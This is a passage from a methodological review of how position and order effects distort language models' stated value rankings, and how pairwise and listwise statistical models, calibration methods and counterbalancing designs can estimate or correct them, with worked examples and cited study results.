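If every pair is ordered correctly in at least 60% of runs, δ is 0.1. The limit then falls below 5% with 240 runs for four values and 413 runs for twenty, so a list five times as long needs less than twice as many runs. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) found the same slow growth in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, using a model where each run orders every pair correctly with the same probability and starts again if its choices form a cycle. In that model, no method needs fewer runs than Kemeny to recover the true ranking.

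Combining rankings from several orders relies on every pair coming out right in more than half of the runs. Shuffling can guarantee this if position affects all items equally. Suppose a model really prefers honesty to kindness. Whichever two positions the items occupy, honesty has the better one in half of the runs and kindness has it in the other half. The position effect therefore balances out, and the model's preference for honesty decides the average. As long as the answers contain some randomness, honesty wins more than half the time, however strong the position effect is. Without randomness, a strong enough position effect would produce a tie.

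Nothing guarantees a majority for the stronger item if position affects some items more than others.

### When more runs make a wrong ranking more certain

Suppose the true strengths are 1.6 for honesty, 1.0 for kindness, 0.5 for fairness and 0 for freedom. Only honesty's score depends on its position. The score gains 3 when honesty comes first in the prompt and loses 1 otherwise, so the changes average zero over the four positions. The model ranks the values by the resulting scores, with no randomness.

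| Place of honesty in the prompt | Score of honesty | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.6 | honesty, kindness, fairness, freedom |
| Second, third or fourth | 0.6 | kindness, honesty, fairness, freedom |

Honesty is actually the strongest value, but it ranks below kindness in three quarters of the orders. Across all 24 orders, honesty gets 54 Borda points and kindness gets 66. The Kemeny ranking also puts kindness first, as would any method that follows the majority. With five random orders, there is a 90% chance that most of the rankings put kindness above honesty, and with 20 orders the chance rises to almost 99%.

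Part of the proof's assumption holds here, since kindness, fairness and freedom are always in the right relative order. But every error involves honesty and goes in the same direction. Counterbalancing doesn't help, because the orders are already perfectly balanced. Split-half agreement doesn't reveal the problem, because both halves would usually put kindness first.

There is evidence that position affects items unequally. The models tested by Yin and colleagues tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B had the least position bias of the judges on average, but it still picked a different best response for 21% to 38% of prompts when balanced orders replaced a fixed one. Xu and colleagues explain that such reversals depend on both the average direction of the bias and how much the individual scores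 vary. Neither study shows how often unequal effects produce a wrong majority in rankings of values.

The example also depends on what "true" means. The same rankings would result if honesty had a strength of 0.6 and gained 4 only when it came first. On that description, kindness is stronger and the combined ranking is correct. Collecting more rankings can't distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict the same answer to every prompt. The researcher has to decide whether a model's preference is its average over all places or its answer in some neutral place, if there is one. Unlike arithmetic, values have no correct order that would decide this, so a combined ranking of values is best described as the model's typical answer over a stated set of orders.

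### Several rankings instead of one

All of these methods assume that a single ranking is worth finding. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that a model's choices often come from a mixture of several rankings. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with random letters as labels.

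Their test detects choices that no single set of scores could produce, even with random noise. If honesty beats kindness at least half the time and kindness beats fairness at least half the time, honesty should beat fairness at least as often as the higher of those two rates. This must hold in Bradley-Terry, Thurstone and any other model that adds independent noise of the same kind to fixed scores. The 30 rankings from earlier fail the test because honesty beats fairness only 60% of the time, and the rule requires at least 87%.

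Small inconsistencies in a model's choices can occur by chance, so Chawla and colleagues simulated choices from a single set of preferences to measure how large these inconsistencies usually are. The observed inconsistencies were significantly larger in nearly all combinations of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

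To rule out order effects, they repeated the test separately for each combination of wording and presentation order, and the excess failures remained. This check is weaker than it looks, because a position effect can create cycles by itself when the item with the lower number in their list always comes first. Suppose honesty, kindness and fairness have scores of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and the item in first place gains 1. If honesty always precedes kindness and both precede fairness, the model's choices form a cycle even though it has a single ranking: honesty beats kindness by 1 to 0.8, kindness beats fairness by 1.8 to 1.6, and fairness beats honesty by 1.6 to 1.

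The main test is stronger evidence on this point because it pools both orders with equal weight. In the same example, fairness beats honesty in both orders and the other two pairs tie, which is consistent with one ranking. A position effect that is the same for every item therefore can't explain the failures in the pooled data, though an effect that differs between items still could.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. The probability that item *i* beats item *j* is

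Σₖ πₖ [αₖ / 2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))],

where πₖ is the share of answers that come from ranking *k*, θᵢₖ is the score of item *i* in that ranking, and αₖ is the share of its answers that are coin tosses. They fitted up to five rankings per model and task, then predicted pairs that the fit had not used. The mixture predicted these at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

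The number of rankings needed to fit a model's answers varied widely. For the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, and it protected children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. Fitting GPT-OSS 20B's answers took the equivalent of 3.9 equally common rankings, and DeepSeek-R1 14B's took 4.9, close to the maximum the fit allowed. Human answers to the same dilemmas also split between rankings. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's ranking. A single average would hide another component, with 26% of the weight, that protected doctors and executives over children and pregnant women.

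Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values, because questions of fact also produced several rankings. One component of DeepSeek-R1's answers about population placed Denver third among the 50 cities, nearly level with New York, while the dominant component placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this factual result structured confusion but interpret the moral components as distinct systems of value. The fit alone doesn't distinguish confusion from values. It also pools the four wordings, so some components may describe how a model responds to a particular wording. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the components have no independent validation and that noise shared between comparisons could look like a mixture.

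The moral comparisons by Wasson and colleagues support the mixture explanation less, since most of their separate sets of choices didn't fit any mixture of rankings. The two studies used different models and items, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to fit a mixture to each presentation order separately as well as to the pooled data.

Full lists make this easier to investigate than pairs do. In the example with 30 rankings, the full lists show that 16 answers follow one order and 10 follow another. The pairwise totals would also fit other combinations, such as 14 rankings of honesty, kindness, fairness; 8 of kindness, fairness, honesty; 4 of kindness, honesty, fairness; and 4 of fairness, honesty, kindness. Researchers who collect full rankings should therefore publish how often each one occurred, or group similar ones if the list is long.

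The researcher should also check which prompts produced each group of rankings. With five runs in each of the six orders, ten prompts list kindness first. If those prompts produced the ten rankings that start with kindness, presentation order explains the split, and the model may have only one preference plus a position effect. If the ten rankings are spread evenly over all six orders, the model is more likely to be switching between two rankings for some other reason, and their average would not accurately describe either one.

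## Estimating the position effect and removing it

Averaging a language model's answers over balanced orders cancels position effects that are the same for every item, but it also makes preferences look weaker than they are. The alternative is to choose a formula for how preference and position combine, and estimate both from the answers. If the formula is right, this measures the strength of preferences without the position effect.

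### A position term for pairs

Suppose a model chooses honesty over kindness with probability 0.95 when honesty comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 0.675.

Davidson and Beaver proposed the standard formula in 1977. It adds a position term, β, to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds(*i* over *j*) = θᵢ − θⱼ + β when *i* comes first, and θᵢ − θⱼ − β when *i* comes second.

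The log-odds of 0.95 and 0.40 are 2.94 and −0.41. Half their sum is the preference for honesty, 1.27, and half their difference is the position effect, 1.67. Without a position effect, the model would choose honesty with probability 0.78.

Published versions of the formula use different scales. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) uses an order effect α equal to twice β, or 3.35 here. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) multiplies the odds by a factor γ equal to e^β, or 5.3 here. Position effects from two studies can be compared directly only if they are on the same scale.

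For a single pair, averaging and the formula always agree on the winner. Let *p*₁ be the probability of choosing honesty when it comes first and *p*₂ the probability when it comes second. Averaging favours honesty if *p*₁ + *p*₂ > 1, which means *p*₁ > 1 − *p*₂. Taking the log-odds of both sides shows that the log-odds of *p*₁ and *p*₂ have a positive sum, so the formula favours honesty too.

The methods differ only on strength. The table shows what averaging does to preferences of different strengths when β is 1.67.

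| Preference in log-odds | Probability without a position effect | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 1.27 | 0.78 | 0.675 |
| 2.54 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this loss for language models that judge pairs of written responses. Let *D* be the probability of choosing the first of two equally good options minus the probability of choosing the second. Near a tie, averaging multiplies the log-odds of a preference by 1 − *D*². A model that picks the first of two equal options 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8, so averaging leaves 36% of a weak preference's log-odds.

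Two models with the same preference can therefore look different. If both prefer honesty to kindness by 0.5 in log-odds, the averaged answers show a 62% preference for honesty in a model with no position effect and a 55% preference in one with a *D* of 0.8.

Liu and colleagues tested the position term on 65,208 published judgments from four datasets. In one dataset, they estimated how strongly each judge's choices respond to differences in quality. Llama 4 Scout's estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the fit included position. Across 15 judges, the ratio between the two estimates closely matched 1 − *D*², with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because when the orders are balanced and the quality gaps are small, the two fits differ by about this factor for any set of answers, even those the formula describes badly.

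Their prediction tests are more informative. Adding the position term reduced log loss, a measure of prediction error, by 14% to 23% on prompts left out of the fit. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses, it moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, which matched the ranking from human votes.

### When the position term changes a ranking

If every pair appears equally often in both orders, adding a position term changes the distances between one model's values but not their ranking. Butler and Whelan note that the fit with the term still predicts each value's actual number of wins, so it ranks the values as the Borda count does.

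Those distances are more reliable with a position term, because averaged answers generally can't fit a plain Bradley-Terry model, as Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *DIAL*. Suppose honesty beats kindness by 1.27 in log-odds and kindness beats fairness by 1.27, so honesty beats fairness by 2.54. With β at 1.67, averaging the probabilities from the two orders reduces the first two differences to 0.73 each and the third to 1.69. The first two now add up to 1.46, not 1.69, although the underlying preferences do add up. Fitting the raw probabilities instead doesn't help, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns against it because the two orders can give inconsistent probabilities. In the worked example, the model chooses honesty with probability 0.95 when honesty comes first and kindness with probability 0.60 when kindness comes first, although the two should add up to 1.

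With unbalanced data, leaving out the position term can change the ranking itself. Suppose a model is indifferent between honesty and kindness, β is 1.67, and honesty comes first in 80% of the prompts. Honesty then wins 71% of the time. A plain Bradley-Terry fit shows a clear preference for honesty, while a fit with a position term shows none.

Even pairs that appear in only one order can help estimate the position term. Cai and colleagues prove which designs allow this. The comparisons must link all the values, directly or through other values, and at least one loop of comparisons must have a nonzero total. To find the total, go around the loop from value to value, adding 1 when the value you leave came first in its prompt and subtracting 1 when it came second. A pair shown in both orders is the shortest loop that works, with a total of 2.

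Suppose a study compares honesty and kindness only with fairness and freedom, and always prints honesty or kindness first. Take the loop from honesty to fairness, kindness, freedom and back to honesty, and count +1 for each step from the value printed first to the one printed second, and −1 for each step the other way. The total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0, so an advantage for the first position can't be distinguished from a preference for honesty and kindness. Running one of the four pairs in both orders solves the problem in principle, although an estimate from one pair will be noisy.

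Cai and colleagues tested five order-sensitive judges on three sets of human preferences, with the order swapped in only 5% of the comparisons. Fits with a position term still predicted human choices about as well as they did with balanced data, while a fit that ignored order did markedly worse. A study with hundreds of values could therefore swap only some of its pairs, if it is reasonable to assume that the position effect is the same for every pair.

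Fitting the term takes little extra work. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes free software that includes it as a "home advantage", the name used in sport. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this approach over average win rates for comparing language models.

### How far to trust the estimated strength

The 0.78 in the worked example depends on the assumption that preference and position add up in log-odds. Suppose instead that the model ignores the items and picks the first option in 55% of its answers, and judges the items properly in the other 45%. If it chooses honesty in 89% of the latter, honesty wins 55% + 45% × 0.89 = 95% of the time when it comes first and 45% × 0.89 = 40% when it comes second. Both explanations fit the data perfectly and imply that the model prefers honesty, but the preference is 78% under the first and 89% under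 the second.

Other pairs can help decide between the two explanations. If a model ignores the items in 55% of its answers, swapping the order should move every pair's win rate by 55 percentage points, however strong the preference. If the effects of position and preference add up in log-odds, the win rate should barely move when the preference is strong. The investment choices that Buchanan and Foster studied fit the second pattern, since the models never picked the same position in both orders when one option was plainly better.

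The formula also assumes that position affects every pair equally, which wasn't true of the good and poor options that Yin and colleagues tested. If β is 1.5 for virtues and −1.5 for moral violations, a fit to an even mixture of the two could give a position effect near zero, even though position strongly affects every pair.

Glickman allows for this variation by replacing the constant effect with one that rises or falls with the average strength of the two items. The idea comes from chess, where strong players may make better use of the first move. In 11,802 decisive games between tournament players, the evidence for this was slight and inconclusive. Butler and Whelan describe a more flexible model that gives each item one score for when it comes first and another for when it comes second. For twenty values, that means estimating 40 scores rather than 20 scores plus one position effect.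 They note that a single effect often fits the data, though sometimes only because there is too little data to reveal a poor fit.

A researcher who has run every pair in both orders can check the assumption by estimating β separately for each pair and plotting the estimates against the average score of the two values. A slope suggests that the effect depends on how highly the values score. If a few pairs are outliers, they may share a value that is unusually sensitive to position.

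These estimates can be noisy. The standard error of a log-odds estimate from *n* answers is about 1 / √(*np*(1 − *p*)). If the 0.95 and 0.40 in the worked example each came from 20 answers, the standard error of the preference would be about 0.56. The range within two standard errors of 1.27 would run from a 54% to a 92% preference for honesty. Token probabilities avoid this sampling error for a given prompt, if the provider makes them available.

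Correction magnifies noise most when position determines nearly every answer. If a model always picks the first option, the log-odds of choosing a given value are infinite in one order and minus infinity in the other, so their average is undefined. A common remedy is to add half an answer to each count. Suppose honesty wins all 20 comparisons when it comes first and none of the 20 when it comes second. The corrected preference is then 50%. If honesty wins one of the second 20, the corrected preference jumps to 64%, while the plain average rises only to 52.5%. In the *OSCAR* data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first response more than 99% of the time. Even after adjusting for position, Liu and colleagues estimated that its choices didn't respond to quality at all.

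Estimating a position effect that doesn't exist can also make a ranking less accurate. In simulations with an unbiased judge, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that a fit with bias terms found 79% of the top items, compared with 86% for a fit without them. Those terms also covered item features such as length, so a position term alone would probably reduce accuracy less. The paper also shows that comparisons can identify a position effect, because a researcher can swap the order of a pair. They can't separate an item's quality from the effect of its length, because the length moves with the item, as the long description of club access did in the hotel study.

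### Position terms for lists

For a choice from a list, each place needs its own position effect. Let *w* be the weight of an item and *c* the weight of its place. The probability that the model chooses item *i* is

*w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ),

where *c*ᵢ belongs to the place item *i* occupies in that prompt. This is the simplified score *s* = *u* + *b* from earlier, with *w* = e^*u* and *c* = e^*b*. Only the ratios between weights matter, so four values need three item parameters and three place parameters.

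A researcher can extend the formula to a full ranking by treating the ranking as a series of choices, as Plackett-Luce does. This assumes that an item's place in the prompt has the same effect at every step. A model that tends to follow each choice with the next item in the prompt breaks that assumption, because the favoured place depends on the previous choice. The formula also fails when position affects some items more than others, as in the earlier example where only honesty gained from coming first. It fails too when neighbouring items influence how the model judges a value.

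To test the formula, the researcher can fit it to some orders and use it to predict the results for the rest. With four values, the researcher could fit it to 12 of the 24 possible orders and test it on the other 12. If the prediction errors are clearly larger than the differences between repeated runs, position and preference don't combine as simply as the formula assumes.

### Calibrating answer probabilities

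An early way to estimate *c* was to ask a question with no content. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced contextual calibration, in which the researcher replaces the text to be classified with a placeholder such as "N/A" and records the probability the model gives each possible answer. The researcher then rescales the model's probabilities for real text, using the factors that would make every answer equally likely for the placeholder. With a 175-billion-parameter model and no worked examples in the prompt, this raised accuracy on a news classification task from 43.9% to 73.9%.

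A placeholder such as "N/A" isn't always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With "N/A" in place of both sentences, the model leans towards "yes", apparently because the two texts match. Correcting for that lean would bias its answers to real questions against "yes".

Estimating the position effect from two placeholders has a similar problem in a value study. With identical options, most of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested had a position effect of at least 2.9 in log-odds, compared with 0.59 for Llama 3.1 70B on real pairs. If a model with that smaller effect prefers honesty to kindness by 1.8, its log-odds of choosing honesty are 1.8 + 0.59 = 2.39 when honesty comes first. Subtracting the placeholder estimate of 2.9 would give −0.51, wrongly making kindness the winner.

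*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* introduced PriDe, which estimates the effect from real questions instead. It shows the model a few questions with their options in every rotation and averages the log-probability of each letter. Each option appears once under each letter, so the content contributes equally to every letter's average, and the remaining differences come from the letters and their positions. For the other questions, PriDe then divides each letter's probability by that letter's estimated weight.

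For a pair, this gives the same result as the position term. In the worked example, the option listed first has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 in the two orders, and the option listed second has 0.05 and 0.40. Averaging the logarithms gives weights of 0.84 for the first position and 0.16 for the second. Dividing 0.95 by 0.84 and 0.05 by 0.16, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives honesty a probability of 0.78.

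PriDe's main advantage is that it needs fewer model calls than rotating every question. For 1,000 four-option questions, running 50 in all four rotations and the other 950 once takes 1,150 calls instead of 4,000. In tests on 20 models, the estimated weights were stable whether they came from 2% or 20% of the questions, and PriDe reduced bias more than partial use of rotations did with a similar number of calls. The weights also transferred reasonably well between subjects, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. The researchers recommend estimating them again when the material changes.

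PriDe needs no correct answers, so it can work for questions about values. Its weights combine label bias with position effects, which is enough to correct prompts in the same format. But PriDe also assumes that the effect is the same for every question. A study that covers both virtues and moral violations should estimate separate weights for each, and it should still run any pair that matters to its conclusions in both orders.

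### Learning position errors from probe lists

STELLA estimates a model's position errors from lists with a known answer. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Models are Not Stable Recommender Systems*) built these lists from users' histories. Each list contained one item the user had chosen and several random ones. They put the chosen item in each position in turn and recorded the position of the item GPT-3.5 ranked first. The results form a matrix like this invented example for three positions.

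| Right answer's place | Model picks first | Model picks second | Model picks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

To correct a new answer, STELLA first gives every place an equal chance of holding the right item. If the model picks the first place, STELLA multiplies these chances by the first column, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, and rescales them to 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. If the model picks the third place, the chances become 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67, because a pick from a place the model usually neglects is stronger evidence.

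STELLA then shuffles the list, asks the model again and updates the chances, up to ten times. It keeps the three results in which the chances are most concentrated on a few items and combines them by Borda count. Accuracy on books, films, music and news was 5% to 20% higher than the average for single answers, although Ma and colleagues report an improvement of over 15% on all four. The 2026 recommendation tests found that the corrected rankings can still disagree strongly with one another.

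A longer probe history can also make the matrix less useful. Using more of each user's past choices improved accuracy for books, films and music but lowered it for news. Ma and colleagues suggest that news preferences change quickly, so older choices predict current ones less accurately.

Questions comparing honesty and kindness have no correct answer, so the researcher would have to take probes from another subject, such as which of two cities is larger. The matrix records how often position causes a mistake, and that rate depends on how hard the probes are. If β is 1.67 and the model prefers the correct answer to each probe by 5 in log-odds, it makes almost no mistakes when the correct answer comes first and errs about 3.5% of the time when it comes second. If the same model is indifferent between honesty and kindness, it picks whichever comes first 84% of the time, but under the matrix,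 each such pick implies a 97% probability that the first value is the better one.

Harder probes would make position errors more visible, but they wouldn't show that the effect is the same for cities and values. Schilcher and colleagues found that position effects vary with the topic. Questions with known answers are more useful for checking that a model reads its options at all than for correcting its answers about values. The best probes for that correction are the study's own pairs, shown in both orders.

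### Models trained to ignore order

All of these corrections adjust the language model's answers without changing the model. Search and recommendation researchers also build models that depend less on order. The simplest way is to shuffle the training lists, which largely removed the effect of input order on average quality in the reranking tests described earlier.

Chao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Make Large Language Model a Better Ranker*, train a model on each list in two orders and penalise it when its output probabilities differ between the two orders. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. They add it to two other training objectives, one for reproducing the correct ranking and one that gives more weight to the mistakes that most affect ranking quality.

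With this training, Llama 2 7B scored 0.693 on nDCG@10 in a single run on lists of 25 films. Averaging three shuffled runs scored 0.684, and averaging five scored 0.703. The single run took 0.25 seconds per list, compared with 0.77 seconds for three runs and 1.38 seconds for five. These results measure ranking quality, not how well rankings from different input orders agree.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models*, built a reranker that encodes each passage separately and gives all passages the same position codes, so no passage is earlier or later than another at that stage. The reranker then scores each passage's relevance using information from the whole list. Reversing or shuffling the input lowered nDCG@10 by at most 1 point out of 100 on four search datasets, even though they hadn't shuffled the training lists. Individual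 rankings may still have changed.

Both methods make sense in search, where any model that finds the relevant passages will do. In preference elicitation, however, the researcher wants to measure the model itself. If retraining makes the model give the same ranking however the options are ordered, that ranking describes the retrained model, whose values may have changed along with its sensitivity to order.

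None of these ranking experiments measures whether that happens. But Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their training weakens the model at tasks other than recommendation, so it affects more than position. Fine-tuning can also change expressed preferences, as *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* showed with American survey answers. That training targeted political opinions, so training for stable rankings might have a much smaller effect on values.

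The problem is worse for values because they have no correct answers. In recommendation, user ratings keep the model from satisfying the order penalty with an arbitrary rule. Without such ratings, a model could avoid the penalty by always ranking the items alphabetically. Training with that penalty alone could therefore replace an unstable preference with a stable one that the training created. Adding human rankings as the correct answers would prevent this, but would also teach the model the preferences the study was supposed to measure.

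A retrained model can still be useful if the researcher first compares it with the original on a sample of pairs, presenting each pair to both models in both orders. If the models' estimated preferences match, the retrained model may be a cheaper way to rank the remaining values. It is also the right model to study if a company plans to release it.

Correcting the answers afterwards avoids this problem, but the corrected preference doesn't describe what users will see either. The model in the worked example prefers honesty with a corrected probability of 0.78, yet it chooses honesty 95% of the time when honesty is listed first and 40% of the time when kindness is. A study should report both rates alongside the corrected preference, because a person who lists kindness first will usually get kindness.

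## Telling indifference from answers fixed by position

Running a comparison in both orders and averaging the answers cancels a position effect, but it also makes a model with no preference look the same as one that always picks the same position. Suppose a researcher asks two models to choose between honesty and kindness 40 times each, with honesty as option A in half the prompts and option B in the other half. One model has no preference and chooses each value half the time. The other answers "B" to every prompt, so it also chooses honesty half the time.

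| Model | Honesty chosen when it is A | Honesty chosen when it is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | about 10 of 20 | about 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Always answers "B" | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% |

If a study publishes only the averages, both models will look balanced. Readers can distinguish them by the counts for each order. The second model shows position lock, so its answers don't reveal whether it has a preference.

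### Even answers to census questions

This problem appeared early in research that gave human surveys to language models. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly census survey. They recorded the probability of each answer letter, first with the options in the survey's order and then averaged over many orders.

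With the options in their original order, the models seemed to differ greatly. But all of them had a substantial bias involving the letter A, and many of the smaller ones almost always answered A. After averaging over different orders, the differences between base models (models without later training to follow instructions) nearly disappeared, and their answers were spread almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. Averaging produces this even split when letters decide the answers. The split describes Americans poorly on, for example, a question about whether a person had given birth in the past 12 months, which most people answer with "no".

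Earlier studies had found that base models' answers were closest to those of people who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that these groups' answers were the most evenly spread. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, but on 19 of the 25 questions they were still closer to an even split.

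### Nine models and 18 dilemmas

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, looked for the same problem in newer models, using questions about values. They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each a choice between two values, such as confidentiality and care, loyalty and fairness, or tradition and innovation. No law or rule settled the choice. Nine models from five companies answered each dilemma with a single letter 40 times, 20 for each order of the options.

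The study summarises each model with two numbers. The extremity index is the average over the dilemmas of

2 × |*p* − 0.5|,

where *p* is the share of the 40 answers that chose the first of the two values. It is 1 if the model always chooses the same value within each dilemma and 0 if every dilemma splits evenly. The lock fraction is the share of dilemmas in which the model's most common letter was the same in both orders.

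In a dilemma between fairness and aggregate benefit, for example, Claude Fable 5 chose fairness in 93% of its answers, which contributed 0.86 to the average. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so *p* was exactly 0.5 and the dilemma contributed 0.

| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| Grok 3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
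| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 |

The three models with low extremity, which would appear the least committed, also have the most locked dilemmas. Across all nine models, the two measures have a correlation of −0.986. Won and colleagues point out that this largely follows from how the measures are defined. A locked dilemma has a *p* near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the extremity index, so a model locked on 11 of 18 dilemmas can score at most about 7/18, or 0.39, however firm its other choices are. Opus scored 0.34. The limit is approximate because a dilemma counts as locked even if the model favors the same letter by a bare majority in each order. Almost any group of models that lock at different rates would produce a strong negative correlation.

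The scores on the unlocked dilemmas better reflect the models' preferences. Opus scored 0.62 on its seven and Sonnet 0.87 on its nine, so Sonnet was about as decided as most other models when it wasn't repeating a letter. These scores can't replace the overall index because each model's score covers a different set of dilemmas.

DeepSeek's score of 0.06 is too low even for an indifferent model. Forty coin tosses rarely split exactly 20 to 20, so a model that tossed a coin for every answer would score about 0.13. A model that answered "B" 95% of the time, as DeepSeek did, would score about 0.05.

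Position lock has less effect on comparisons of whether two models choose opposite values, because a locked model stays near 50% and so can't clearly oppose any other. Won and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Grok 3 chose opposite values on ten of the 18 dilemmas, counting only those where both models were more than 10 percentage points from an even split. Their disagreement is therefore much better established than any difference in how firmly two models hold the same view.

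### How much locking chance would produce

An indifferent model will sometimes favour the same letter in both orders by chance. With 20 coin tosses in one order, "A" has a 41.2% chance of a majority, "B" has the same chance, and the remaining 17.6% are ties. The chance that the same letter wins in both orders is

2 × 0.412² = 0.339,

or about six dilemmas out of 18. Won and colleagues compare the observed locks with this floor. DeepSeek's 18 are far above it. An indifferent model would reach Opus's 11 less than 2% of the time, but it would reach Sonnet's nine about 12% of the time, so they treat Sonnet's case as undetermined.

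That is probably too cautious, because the test assumes that Sonnet is indifferent on all 18 dilemmas, and its score of 0.87 on the unlocked nine rules this out. If Sonnet instead has real preferences on those nine and picks at random with even odds on the rest, about three of the rest should look locked. The chance that all nine of them would look locked is well under one in a thousand.

The majority vote also discards information, since it treats a split of 11 to 9 the same as 20 to 0. A better test, which needs no additional answers, counts how often the model gives each letter across all 40 answers to a dilemma. A model that chooses by content gives each letter about 20 times, because its preferred value has each letter in half the prompts. An indifferent model gives one letter 27 times or more in only about 4% of dilemmas. With 27 as the threshold, an indifferent model would produce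 less than one false lock in 18 dilemmas on average, compared with six under the majority vote.

### What the client and the reasoning setting change

The results in the table depend on how the researchers accessed each model. They used the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers, which adds its own instructions to the prompt. They used DeepSeek through a general-purpose agent program that left little room for reasoning (text a model generates to work through a question before answering). They then repeated the dilemmas through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), which add no such instructions, and again with reasoning enabled. Each cell below gives the lock fraction, then the extremity.

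| Model | Client program | Direct API | API with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 / 0.34 | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.22 / 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.28 / 0.79 | 0.17 / 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.06 / 0.77 | 0.11 / 0.85 | 0.06 / 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.00 / 0.06 | no usable answers | 0.22 / 0.63 |

Opus went from 11 locked dilemmas to 7 and then to 4. A researcher using only the client program would have described it as nearly neutral on many of these values, while one using the API would have found fairly firm choices. Won and colleagues conclude that the low score was a fault of the measurement, but they don't regard either reading as the model's true values.

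They describe the three columns as permitting progressively more reasoning, but the evidence that reasoning caused the change is weaker than the evidence that how the models were accessed did. For Opus and Sonnet, reasoning was off in both of the first two columns, so the first drop in locking and the whole rise in extremity came from switching to the API. Even at the maximum reasoning setting, Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers, and on nine of the 18 dilemmas it never did. The second drop in locking amounts to three dilemmas. DeepSeek's drop is much larger, but its client and its reasoning setting changed at the same time.

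Won and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of a later model, Claude Opus 5, over five levels, with the dilemmas in English. The share of answers with reasoning rose from 0% to 21.8%, while extremity stayed between 0.93 and 0.96 and no level had more than one locked dilemma. They take this as evidence that too little reasoning doesn't explain their main result. But Opus 5 had almost no locking at the lowest level, so more reasoning could hardly reduce it. A model that locks often would test this better. In the investment choices described earlier, the position effect grew when Buchanan and Foster had small models explain their thinking first, so reasoning doesn't reliably reduce the effect.

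There is clearer evidence that added instructions affect the answers. Won and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, sending the dilemmas through the API with and without a set of instructions like those in agent programs. Adding the instructions changed the share of answers choosing the first value by an average of 17 percentage points per dilemma for Opus and 13 for Sonnet. Random variation between two sets of 40 answers would change the share by at most about 9 points on average. Opus also refused to answer 85 times out of 720 without the instructions and never refused with them. The added instructions did not reproduce the results from the subscription program, whose own instructions are not public.

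The language of the prompt also mattered. In one comparison, Opus 4.8 reasoned before 21% of its answers in Korean and 78% in English. Over the API, its extremity was 0.66 in Korean and 0.82 in English. A result near 50% therefore describes a model used with a particular client, settings and language, and a study should report all three.

### Whether a fixed letter can mean "no preference"

*Utility Engineering* interprets position lock differently, as a way for a model to express indifference when the prompt forces a choice. In its main example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. It picks the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000, and the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000. At $3,000, it answers "A" in both orders. The letter determines the answer only when the two options are close in value. If the model is indifferent between them, the 50% average across the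 two orders is the correct result.

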